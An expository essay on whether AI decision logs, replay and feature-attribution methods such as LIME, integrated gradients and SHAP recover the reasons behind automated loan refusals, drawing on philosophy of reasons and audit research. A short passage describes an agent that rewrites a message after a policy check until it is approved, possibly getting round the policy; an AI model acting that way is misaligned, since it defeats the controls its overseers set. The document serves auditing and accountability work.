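# Whether technical logging and explanation can capture the reasons behind AI decisions

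## The question and three kinds of reason

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions for an employee to approve. The person a decision is about, called the decision subject, often wants to know the reason for it, and a regulator or court may too. Engineers can keep a log, a stored record of what the system received, did and produced, with times and versions. They can also calculate which parts of the input most influenced the decision, or examine the numbers inside the system while it runs. If the system produces text, they can prompt it to explain its decision. Whether any of these methods recovers the reason for the decision depends on what a reason is, and philosophers use the word in several senses.

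Suppose a person applies to a bank for a £10,000 loan. The applicant earns £28,000 a year, which is low for a loan of that size, and already owes £21,000. A learned model, which is a program whose rule is derived from past cases rather than written by a programmer, estimates a 34 per cent chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank lends only when that figure is below 20 per cent, so its software sends a refusal within seconds, and no employee looks at the file. The applicant writes back to ask why.

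A model of this sort is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and produces a number. Each number it takes in is an input feature, such as income, existing debt or years at the current address. The output also depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. To train the model, developers run it on many old cases with known outcomes, measure its errors, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the errors. After many rounds, they have a trained model. Many models are neural networks, which calculate in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the one before it, combines them according to the weights and produces a new list. A large language model is a very big neural network trained to continue text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language-model agents, which are large language models that developers have given the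 ability to act in the world. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools such as a web browser, and runs in a loop, making one decision after another. A bank might have an agent collect the applicant's documents, run the scoring model and write the refusal letter.

FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, part of an AI governance framework for the financial industry, asks firms to log AI agents so fully that the record contains all their "actions, reasoning processes, and decision factors". For less risky uses, FINOS allows less detailed logging, which lets a firm reconstruct what happened but not why. This implies that a firm can learn why from the fuller logs. Some software engineering definitions are similarly ambitious. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) cites a technical report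 that defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing", and objects that nothing in the traced record settles whether an element meets such a definition.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman, Lucie, who is refused a mortgage because a neural network, SmartCredit, has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, which has ten layers of 128 units each and about 150,000 weighted connections. It explains that the network was trained on millions of old cases scored by human assessors. It also lets her see her own data, a list of about 100,000 integers, and follow the arithmetic through the layers to the final score. Lucie wants to know whether the cause was her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film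 she follows on Twitter. The bank can't tell her. The case is fictional, and a real lender could tell her more, since methods for scoring such factors exist. But it does show that someone can have every number in a calculation and still not know why it gave the result it did.

At the end of the book, Cappelen and Dever say that Lucie has a right to a justifying reason, and they admit that they have given her no way to get one. They also note that philosophers separate normative, motivating and explanatory reasons, but leave open which of these, if any, explainable AI (the research field that tries to make AI decisions understandable) should look for. That choice has to come first, because a method can be good at finding one kind of reason and irrelevant to another.

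### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The classification comes from the philosophy of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (Alvarez and Way, 2016) pairs each kind of reason with a different question about an action: whether anything favours it, what consideration the agent acted on, and what explains it.

A *normative reason* is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action or decision. This wording is close to that of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thought that nobody could explain the notion in more basic terms. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, because they think only what is true can support an action. A single normative reason rarely settles what to do. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) illustrates this with someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner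 and finds a child drowning. The child's danger outweighs the promise, so the rescue is right overall. The promise is still a reason to go to dinner, though, and the friend may deserve an apology.

A *motivating reason* is a consideration that an agent took to favour an action and acted on. It need not be a good reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be the minister's motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in child obesity would still be a normative reason for the tax, even though she didn't act on it.

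An *explanatory reason* is any fact that helps explain why something happened, whether or not anyone acted on it. *How many kinds of reasons?* (Alvarez, 2009) argues for distinguishing explanatory reasons from motivating reasons, though many philosophers have treated them as the same. Treating them as the same causes few problems in ordinary cases. In the paper's example, Mike sells his car because he needs cash, and that need both motivates him and explains the sale. In other cases the two differ. Fred gives a lot of money to charity because he is generous, but he does not see his generosity as a reason to give. Angie missed a party because she forgot about it, so her absence has an explanation but no motivating reason.

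Explanatory reasons also apply to things that have no point of view. A rise in pressure can be the reason why an explosion occurred, but it is not the explosion's reason for occurring. Alvarez concludes that motivating reasons have more in common with normative reasons than with explanatory ones, since an agent who acts on a consideration takes it to make the action right in some respect. The distinction matters for AI because finding out why a system produced an output does not yet show that the system had a reason for producing it.

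The differences between the kinds of reason are clearest when someone acts on a mistake. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit (2001) imagines that he falsely believes his hotel is on fire and jumps into a canal. Given his belief, jumping may be the rational thing to do. Yet he has no normative reason to jump; he only thinks he does. His motivation came from the false belief. Parfit then supposes that the canal is frozen and that he hasn't noticed. The ice is a normative reason not to jump, but it cannot motivate him because he doesn't know about it. A person can therefore act on a consideration that doesn't support the action while being unaware of a strong reason against it. The example goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and motivation* (1997).

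Parfit writes of a "motivating or explanatory reason" as if these were one thing, but Alvarez and Way separate them in a similar case. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so even someone who thought that infidelity could favour a killing would find no normative reason for this one. The consideration Othello acts on, her infidelity, is false, but it is true that he believes in it, and that fact explains the killing. Alvarez would call the infidelity a merely apparent reason, because she holds that all reasons are facts, while others say that people sometimes act on false reasons. This disagreement matters little for the loan, as long as the consideration is kept separate from the fact that someone believed it.

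A single fact can be a reason of all three kinds, so the labels don't divide facts into three sorts. Dancy (2000), in *Practical Reality*, treats them as reminders of which question is under discussion. In Alvarez's example, a drop in temperature is a reason for her to bring her tulips indoors, Mrs B's reason for bringing in hers, and the reason why Alvarez's tulips, still outside, died. An applicant's debts can likewise be all three kinds of reason when a loan is refused. "Because of the applicant's debts" might refer to what raised the model's estimate, what a loan officer had in mind, or why lending the money would be unwise. Because the wording is the same in each case, people can easily establish one of these things and believe they have established the others.

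### What the reasons for the refusal could be

Many facts help explain why the applicant did not get a loan. The applicant owed £21,000. The model's estimate was 34 per cent and the bank's limit was 20. The training data included past cases of people with similar debts who had failed to repay. These are all explanatory reasons, and which of them makes a good answer depends on who is asking and what they already know. Alvarez can say that her tulips died because the spring was unusually cold, or because she failed to bring them in, depending on what her listener takes for granted. Similarly, an applicant who hopes to try again next year needs to hear about the debt, while an auditor may care more about the training data. But a fact that played no part in producing the refusal is not an explanatory reason for it, even if it would look sensible in a letter.

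A loan officer who turned the applicant down would normally have had in mind something she took to favour refusing, though she could have been wrong about it, as Parfit was about the fire. It is unclear whether the model had anything of the kind. The bank's managers acted on considerations when they bought the model and set the limit at 20 per cent, but they never saw this file. Philosophers dispute whether an AI system can take anything to favour an action, so the motivating reason for the refusal is whatever the system acted on, if anything.

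Another kind of reason is one that would make refusing the loan right. A probable failure to repay counts against lending, for the bank's sake and arguably for the applicant's own. Other facts may count in favor of lending. For example, the applicant might need the money for a car to take a better job. If no input feature carries that information, the car is to the model roughly what the ice was to Parfit, because it bears on what the bank should do but has no influence on what happens. Knoks and Slavkovik add that citing the considerations for and against an action can explain why it is right overall, but explaining why any one of those considerations counts takes a substantive moral theory. People who agree that the debt matters may disagree about why.

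### Three claims about technical records

The claim that technical records capture the reasons for the refusal could mean any of three things. "Technical records" here means logs, explanations that engineers compute from the model, findings about its internals, and any reasons the system has stated.

- The *explanatory claim* is that the records contain the facts that brought the refusal about, or let someone work them out.
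- The *motivating claim* is that the records show which considerations the system took to favour refusing and acted on. It can be true only if there were some.
- The *normative claim* is that the records show what makes refusing right.

Each claim needs a separate test, because evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Suppose that the applicant really owes £2,100 and a clerk typed an extra zero. The log is complete, and it records that the model received the figure 21,000 and returned 34 per cent. The explanatory claim may also be true. But the actual debt gives the bank little or no reason to refuse, and nobody could tell this from the log alone, since the wrong figure looks like any other. Conversely, an officer who reviews a file by hand may find ample grounds for refusing without knowing how the model arrived at its number. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) draws a related distinction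 between explaining how a decision came about and justifying it, though Knoks and Slavkovik observe that AI researchers have not agreed on definitions of either word.

Separating the claims also weakens an argument against searching a model's network for its reasons. Cappelen and Dever point out that people have long explained and justified their actions without knowing anything about the neural networks in their own brains. Such knowledge is therefore unnecessary for giving reasons, and they find it very tempting to conclude that it is also irrelevant. That doesn't follow, and the argument has most force for motivating and normative reasons, which people usually give when asked to account for themselves. Explanatory reasons are different because they can be found without the person's own account. Low blood sugar can explain why a man snapped at a colleague, and a doctor can discover this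 by testing his blood, whatever the man says. A model's internals could likewise hold explanatory reasons for a refusal, even if they hold no consideration that anything acted on.

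## What logs record and what they leave open

When the applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, the bank can most easily consult its log. For a simple scoring model, one entry might contain the time, the input features, the model's version number, the estimate of 34 per cent and the limit of 20. If an agent collects the documents, runs the model and writes the letter, the log has to cover many more steps. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, an auditing tool that logs an agent's standing instructions (the system prompt), the full text the software passes to the language model before each call, every use of a tool, and every change to the files in the agent's workspace. A researcher can then read what the model received instead of inferring it from the final output.

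| Item in the log | What an investigator can establish from it | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Which figures and text the system received | Whether they were true |
| Outputs | What the system returned | Whether the model or the surrounding software produced it |
| Model and prompt versions | Which model and instructions the bank requested | Whether the supplier ran that model |
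| Retrieved documents | Which documents the model had in its input | Whether they affected the output |
| Tool calls | Which programs the agent used, and with what results | Who authorised their use |
| Approvals | Who approved a step, and when | Whether that person examined it |
| Reasoning text | What the model wrote before its answer | Whether the text is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the answer |

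The row for outputs is needed because a logged output may not be a decision the model wrote. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), the test software extracted each decision from the model's text. When it found no permitted answer, it entered the last option on the task's list, which for compliance cases was "investigate". The logs don't distinguish these defaults from decisions the model wrote. If a bank's software worked this way, a logged refusal might be a default, explained by a line of ordinary code.

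Missing details can make a log entry nearly useless. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits the query and the data returned. It also describes an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the sent email, nobody can tell whether the agent was working normally or getting round the policy.

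The records needed to investigate an AI decision may exist but be kept in different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank chatbot that steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank would need to know which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and settings it used, who approved them, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

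*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) suggests that this scattering matters a good deal. In its experiment, a language model searched for evidence in 44 run records from a system that develops trading strategies. When the files were ordered by stage of work and linked to each other, the model found everything it looked for, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files lacked that organisation, the model found 43.2 per cent of the evidence, and the researchers could not replay any of the decisions. The model had a limited number of lookups, so an investigator who could make more might have done better with the disorganised files.

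### Replaying a decision

Replay means running a system again from its log to reproduce its output. It requires the same inputs, weights, software and settings. If replay works, the investigator has good evidence that the log contains everything the output depended on, and can then change an input to see how the output changes. Replay should be fairly easy for a small scoring model on the bank's own computer, but it is harder for language models.

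A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value called the seed, so engineers who log the seed can reproduce them. Engineers can also set a control called the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token.

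The same prompt can produce different texts even with the temperature at zero, a setting that should make the output identical every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

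The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and the model then continues from different text. To replay the applicant's case exactly on such a server, the bank might need to know how busy the server was at the time.

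*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that storing the seed controls the sampling but not these numerical differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the number or version of the processors could also change a model's responses significantly. The problem was worst in models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering, where a small early difference can grow until it affects the accuracy of the final answer.

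Engineers can fix this, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a version with an average slowdown of about 34 per cent. This version also accepts a seed for each request, so even randomly sampled text repeats. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that achieving exact repetition is an engineering problem and that no fundamental limit prevents it. That seems right for an organisation that controls the weights, the software and the hardware, but a bank that rents a language model over the internet may control none of them.

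The supplier may also change the model without telling anyone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases, so a log containing only that name would not identify the model. All nine companies also offer dated or numbered versions, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety evaluation. TRACE logs both the model name the researcher requested and the name the supplier reported, which helps, but researchers still have to trust that the supplier's report is accurate.

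The hosting company Replicate already uses a better method, identifying each model version by a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. A customer who logs the hash can later check whether the model is the same. Abraham and Bucknall looked only at what companies disclose publicly, and a large bank might be able to negotiate for more information in its contract.

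Some developers avoid the problem by storing the model's responses. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), replay means feeding the stored responses back to the rest of the software without running the model again. This works even after the supplier has withdrawn the model, and it can show whether the bank's own software handled a response properly. But it can't show what the model would have answered if the applicant's debt had been lower, because no such answer was stored. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that an organisation can trace a decision without rerunning the model, as long as it can reconstruct which checks the result passed and why the process accepted it. That is a reasonable standard for the process, but it leaves open why the model produced the result.

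### Identifying the whole configuration

A new system prompt, an extra tool or different search settings can change an agent's decisions while the model's weights stay the same. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, the independent researcher Rashid Azarang surveyed whether 47 software platforms keep a record of the whole configuration. Of these, 20 are for testing and releasing software and 27 are for running models and agents. Azarang graded each platform "default", "opt-in" or "absent" on four kinds of record: a hash of the released file, the name of whoever approved the release with the time, a record of origin, and a hash of the whole configuration. A second pass repeated all 188 grades without access to the first.

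Azarang found no platform that records a hash of the whole configuration by default. Two of the 27 model and agent platforms offer a partial form of this as an option. Sixteen of the 27 give the configuration a fixed version name or number by default, but this is a weaker safeguard because the contents can change while the label stays the same. On Google's Vertex AI, for example, a numbered version of an agent contains the addresses of stored files, not the files' contents. Thirteen of the 20 release platforms keep approval records by default, as do 8 of the 27 model and agent platforms.

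The two passes agreed on the whole-configuration grade for 43 of the 47 platforms, and the second pass on its own also found no default. But Azarang used the AI model Claude for both passes, so they are probably less independent than two human graders would be. The survey also covers companies' documentation, which may differ from what their platforms do. A single counterexample would overturn the result, and Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

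Azarang's three levels of record-keeping help show what logs leave out. *Provenance* covers where a thing came from, such as which supplier trained the bank's model. *Traceability* covers how things relate, such as which test report and which approval belong to which release. *Justifiability* covers whether the evidence available at the time was enough to license the release, and it is the only one of the three that a release can fail. The paper describes a company whose automatic checks approved a release based on fourteen test records, all of which had an empty field for the identity of the tested system. None of the company's own checks detected the omission, but a test of justifiability would have blocked the release.

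This is narrower than justification, which requires normative reasons. A bank could show that it tested exactly the system it released, and that the right manager then approved it, even if its 20 per cent limit was unreasonable.

### Authority and missing records

A log can also record everything an agent did and still omit who authorised those actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) observes that a history of tool calls may show that an agent sent a message without showing which user's request authorised the recipient or which company policy permitted the message. In the loan case, the log might show that the agent emailed the refusal at 14:02, but not whether the bank had authorised the agent to refuse applicants or only to pass doubtful cases to an employee.

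Shi and DiFranzo checked what a reader could learn from 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described how the system records an agent's actions. Only 17 were clear about the limits of the agent's authority, 6 about the point at which someone or something could stop a consequential action, and 1 about how an affected person could challenge the result. One researcher coded the sample, which was chosen for its detail, and the systems may have controls that nobody has published. The counts therefore reflect what developers and researchers find worth describing and can't be used to estimate how many agents lack these controls.

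One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues distinguish three results when an auditor compares a log with a rule: the system complied, it broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. Suppose the bank's rule is that an employee must approve every refusal. If no field in the log shows, directly or indirectly, whether an employee did so, recording more events of the same kind won't help. An investigator also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. In a system that Nian and colleagues discuss, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Checking and recording a tool call in this way added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

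If the log is missing, some information may survive in the text that the agents wrote. Nian and colleagues report on a technique that uses secret keys to bias each agent's choice of tokens slightly, leaving a statistical pattern that an auditor with the keys can detect. In tests on teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test with every agent identifier removed, agent-level attribution fell to between 21 and 25 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for the comparison methods. The technique works only if someone has set it up in advance. It can help to establish which agent wrote the sentence refusing the loan, but not whether the refusal complied with the bank's policy or why the agent wrote it.

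### What European law requires of logs

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to technically allow for the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must make it possible to identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after its release and help the organisation using it monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces against a database. These logs must record at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

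These duties don't apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include credit scoring, which falls under access to essential services. For high-risk systems that are products under other EU safety laws, or safety components of such products, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

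*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not be enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from oversight that nobody exercised. Even on this reading, Article 12 covers tracing and monitoring how a system functions and does not require the log to contain a reason for each decision. The Act deals with explanations to affected people separately.

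### A complete log

Suppose the bank overcomes all these difficulties and stores every weight, random number and activation (the list of numbers a layer produces for one input). It also stores the software, down to the order of the additions. Anyone with this log can reproduce the refusal exactly, but whether they can understand it depends on the model.

Suppose first that the model is a simple points system. It starts at 5 per cent, adds 1 point for every £1,000 the applicant owes, and adds 8 more if the applicant earns less than £30,000. The applicant owes £21,000 and earns £28,000, so the estimate is 5 + 21 + 8 = 34 per cent. The log is a few lines long and makes the reason for the figure obvious. Now suppose the model is a neural network like SmartCredit. As in Lucie's case, the applicant could follow all the arithmetic and still not know whether the debt mattered more than the income.

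*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, by the philosopher John Zerilli, has terms for this difference. A system is *fathomable* if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time, as with the points system. It is *intelligible* if a person can inspect it part by part, even if there is too much to hold in mind. A points system with 5,000 lines would be intelligible, since each line adds its points regardless of the others. A system is *tractable* if every step is a definite calculation that a computer can carry out. All technical systems are tractable, but Zerilli argues that deep neural networks are neither intelligible nor fathomable. The effect of the debt in such a network can depend on the income, the address and everything else in the input, so a single weight has no meaning that someone could look up.

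A complete log makes a network as tractable as possible, but recording more numbers doesn't by itself make the network intelligible. Zerilli compares networks to what the psychologist David Marr described as processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a refusal were like that, the log would already be the shortest full explanation of it. Zerilli's further claim that networks are, in a sense, opaque in principle seems too strong. The argument for it is that tracing so many interactions is impossible in practice, and researchers have had some success in finding structure inside networks by experiment.

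The complete log only partly supports the explanatory claim. It contains every fact about the calculation that led to the refusal, but it doesn't identify the few that would answer the applicant's question. It also leaves out facts from before the calculation began, such as a clerk's typing error or the old cases in the training data. Its main advantage is that it allows experiments. An engineer can lower the debt to £15,000, keep everything else the same, rerun the model and see how far the estimate falls.

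## Feature attributions: how much each input counted

Rerunning the model with a lower debt tests one change, but the applicant's file may contain dozens of input features, and the bank would like to know which mattered most. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to one output. These scores are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning a method separate from the model computes them after the decision. Using the scores, the bank could write that it refused the loan mainly because of the applicant's debt and partly because of the low income. Whether that explanation is true depends on how the method defines a contribution.

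### How three methods calculate the scores

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which imitates a complicated model near one input with a much simpler one. To explain the refusal, the software makes up several thousand applicants by randomly changing parts of the real applicant's file, and runs the bank's model on each. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few features that matches the model's outputs as closely as possible, especially for the invented applicants most like the real one. The weights in that sum are the features' scores.

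LIME can reveal a fault that ordinary testing misses. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that classified messages as being about atheism or Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that, for one message, the model had relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. LIME had identified a real but bad reason for the output. However, the method depends on the model behaving roughly like a weighted sum near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if it doesn't, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind, though the software can measure and report how well its weighted sum matches the model.

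Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses slopes. The slope for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. The gradient is the list of these slopes. The gradient at the applicant's own figures can be misleading. Suppose the estimated risk rises by 1 percentage point for every £1,000 of debt up to £15,000, and then stays level. At £21,000 the slope is zero, which suggests that debt made no difference, although it added 15 percentage points to the estimated risk.

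To avoid this, the engineer chooses a baseline, such as an applicant with no debts, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real applicant, adding up the slopes along the way. The score for feature *i* is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model, x is the applicant's input, x′ is the baseline, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. In the example, the average slope along the line is 15/21 of a point per £1,000, and multiplying by 21 gives the correct 15 points. The scores for all the features add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline, a property called completeness. As Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the method can't handle models made of many decision trees, because their outputs move in jumps and have no useful slopes. A decision tree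 is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, with a fixed output at the end of each path.

SHAP works on any model. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The software starts from the average output for a reference population and fixes the features at the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the average moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features came earlier, so each feature's score is its average step over all possible orders. With n features, the formula is

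φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. Here v(S) is the average output with the features in S fixed, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

The points system from the last section (5 per cent, plus 1 point per £1,000 of debt and 8 for an income below £30,000) is an easy first example. Suppose the average applicant owes £9,000 and half of all applicants earn less than £30,000. The average estimate is 5 + 9 + 4 = 18 per cent. The applicant's debt gets a score of 12, because it is £12,000 above average, and the low income gets 4. Adding both to the average gives 34 per cent.

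### Averaging over the missing features

The Shapley formula doesn't specify how to handle the features outside S when calculating v(S). One option, conditional averaging, takes their values only from people in the population who match the applicant on the features in S. Marginal or interventional averaging takes them from the whole population, whether or not they normally occur together with the applicant's values for the features in S.

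Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show why this matters with a small example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. In loan terms, suppose a model refuses everyone with a low income and ignores postcode. Half the population has a low income, and all of them live in one postcode while everyone else lives in another. Take a low-income applicant, and let an output of 1 mean refusal. With conditional averaging, fixing the postcode also fixes the income, so the average output rises from 0.5 to 1 as soon as either feature is fixed. Each feature scores 0.25. With marginal averaging, income scores 0.5 and postcode scores 0.

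Janzing and colleagues argue that only marginal averaging is right, because it matches an intervention, a deliberate change to one input to see whether the output changes. This seems correct for explaining what produced the refusal, since the postcode played no part in the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional averaging could lead an auditor to conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. In their test on diabetes data, a model ignored seven of its ten features, but conditional averaging still gave those seven non-zero scores. The drawback of marginal averaging is that it runs the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur, such as a low income in the richer postcode.

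Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but estimated them by assuming that the features were independent, which amounts to marginal averaging. Both versions are still in use, and both are called SHAP. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reports that the marginal version is the one mainly used in practice. The kind of average can determine whether a feature's score is zero, so a bank's record of a SHAP score is incomplete if it doesn't state which kind was used.

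### One refusal under different comparisons

Suppose the bank replaces its model with a single rule that refuses anyone with low income and high debt. The output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. The applicant has both low income and high debt, so the output is 1. In the reference population, 50 per cent have low income and 20 per cent have high debt. The two features are independent, so both kinds of averaging give the same result, and the rule refuses 10 per cent of the population.

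| Features fixed at the applicant's values | Average output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 |
| Low income | 0.2 |
| High debt | 0.5 |
| Low income and high debt | 1 |

If the software fixes income first, the average rises by 0.1, then by another 0.8 when it fixes debt. If it fixes debt first, the average rises by 0.4, then by another 0.5 when it fixes income. The mean rise over the two orders is 0.3 for income and 0.6 for debt, so debt seems to have counted twice as much.

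The rule treats the two features alike. It refuses only when both problems are present, so fixing either one would have got the applicant the loan. If 20 per cent of the population had low income and 50 per cent had high debt, the scores would swap to 0.6 for income and 0.3 for debt, even though the model and the applicant had not changed.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that a marginal SHAP score is the average of the scores from comparing the applicant with each member of the population, which makes the swap easier to understand. In the original population, four people in ten have low income but not high debt, so debt accounts for the whole difference between them and the applicant. One in ten has high debt but not low income, so income accounts for the whole difference. Four in ten have neither, so debt and income share the credit equally. One in ten has both, so there is no difference to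 explain. Debt therefore gets (4 + 2)/10 and income gets (1 + 2)/10.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider such unequal scores a defect because readers might think the model treats the features differently. Janzing and colleagues reply that the scores explain why an output is far from average, and a rarer value contributes more to that. They are right about what the scores measure, so 0.6 and 0.3 explain why the bank refused this applicant when it accepts most others. But an applicant who reads that debt "counted twice as much" will probably take it as a description of the bank's rule instead.

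The choice of comparison can also make the scores more useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a loan applicant with someone who has the same age and other fixed characteristics, so that those features get no credit and the scores cover only what the applicant could change.

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with one reference person who has neither problem, changing the features one at a time from the reference person's values to the applicant's. Under the "and" rule, the first change does nothing and the second causes the refusal. The second feature gets all the credit, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5. If the rule is instead to refuse when income is low *or* debt is high, the first change causes the refusal and the second adds nothing. The average is again 0.5 each.

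Paying off the debt would be enough to get the applicant the loan under the "and" rule but not under the "or" rule. Nobody could tell from the scores which rule the bank uses.

Using the whole population as the reference would separate these two rules, because the "or" rule would give each feature 0.2. But in general, many different models can still produce the same scores, because SHAP condenses the averages for every possible set of features into one score per feature. A count by Günther and colleagues implies that with 20 features, 20 scores summarise more than a million unknown averages.

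### How confidence in the scores declined

Mathematical proofs have not settled which method to use, though for a time they seemed to. Lundberg and Lee argued that only Shapley values satisfy three reasonable conditions, and Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar case for integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi replied that the Shapley proof does not specify how to calculate v(S), so it can be used to justify several methods with very different results. They also found a counterexample to part of the proof. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims for integrated gradients, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) supplied corrected versions.

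The corrected proofs show which conditions lead to which method, but someone still has to choose the conditions. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because only the smaller number affects the output along the straight line from baseline to input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

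Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. In 86 per cent of the responses to a separate survey of 24 data scientists, the respondent either settled such conflicts arbitrarily, for example by picking a favourite method, or had no way of settling them.

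Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest provider could also manipulate LIME and SHAP. Günther and colleagues give an example of one way to do this. Even when two features always have the same value in real data, marginal SHAP runs the model on cases where they differ. A lender could set the model's outputs for these non-existent applicants to produce almost any SHAP scores it liked, without changing any real decision.

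Scores computed honestly can also mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and a further condition called linearity, as SHAP and integrated gradients both do. For sufficiently flexible models, someone who sees only these scores may do no better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose a model's only feature is debt, and it estimates a 34 per cent risk for a debt of £21,000 and 12 per cent on average. Completeness forces the score for debt to be 22 points whether the estimate is rising, falling or level at £21,000, so the score can't show the applicant whether paying off £1,000 would help.

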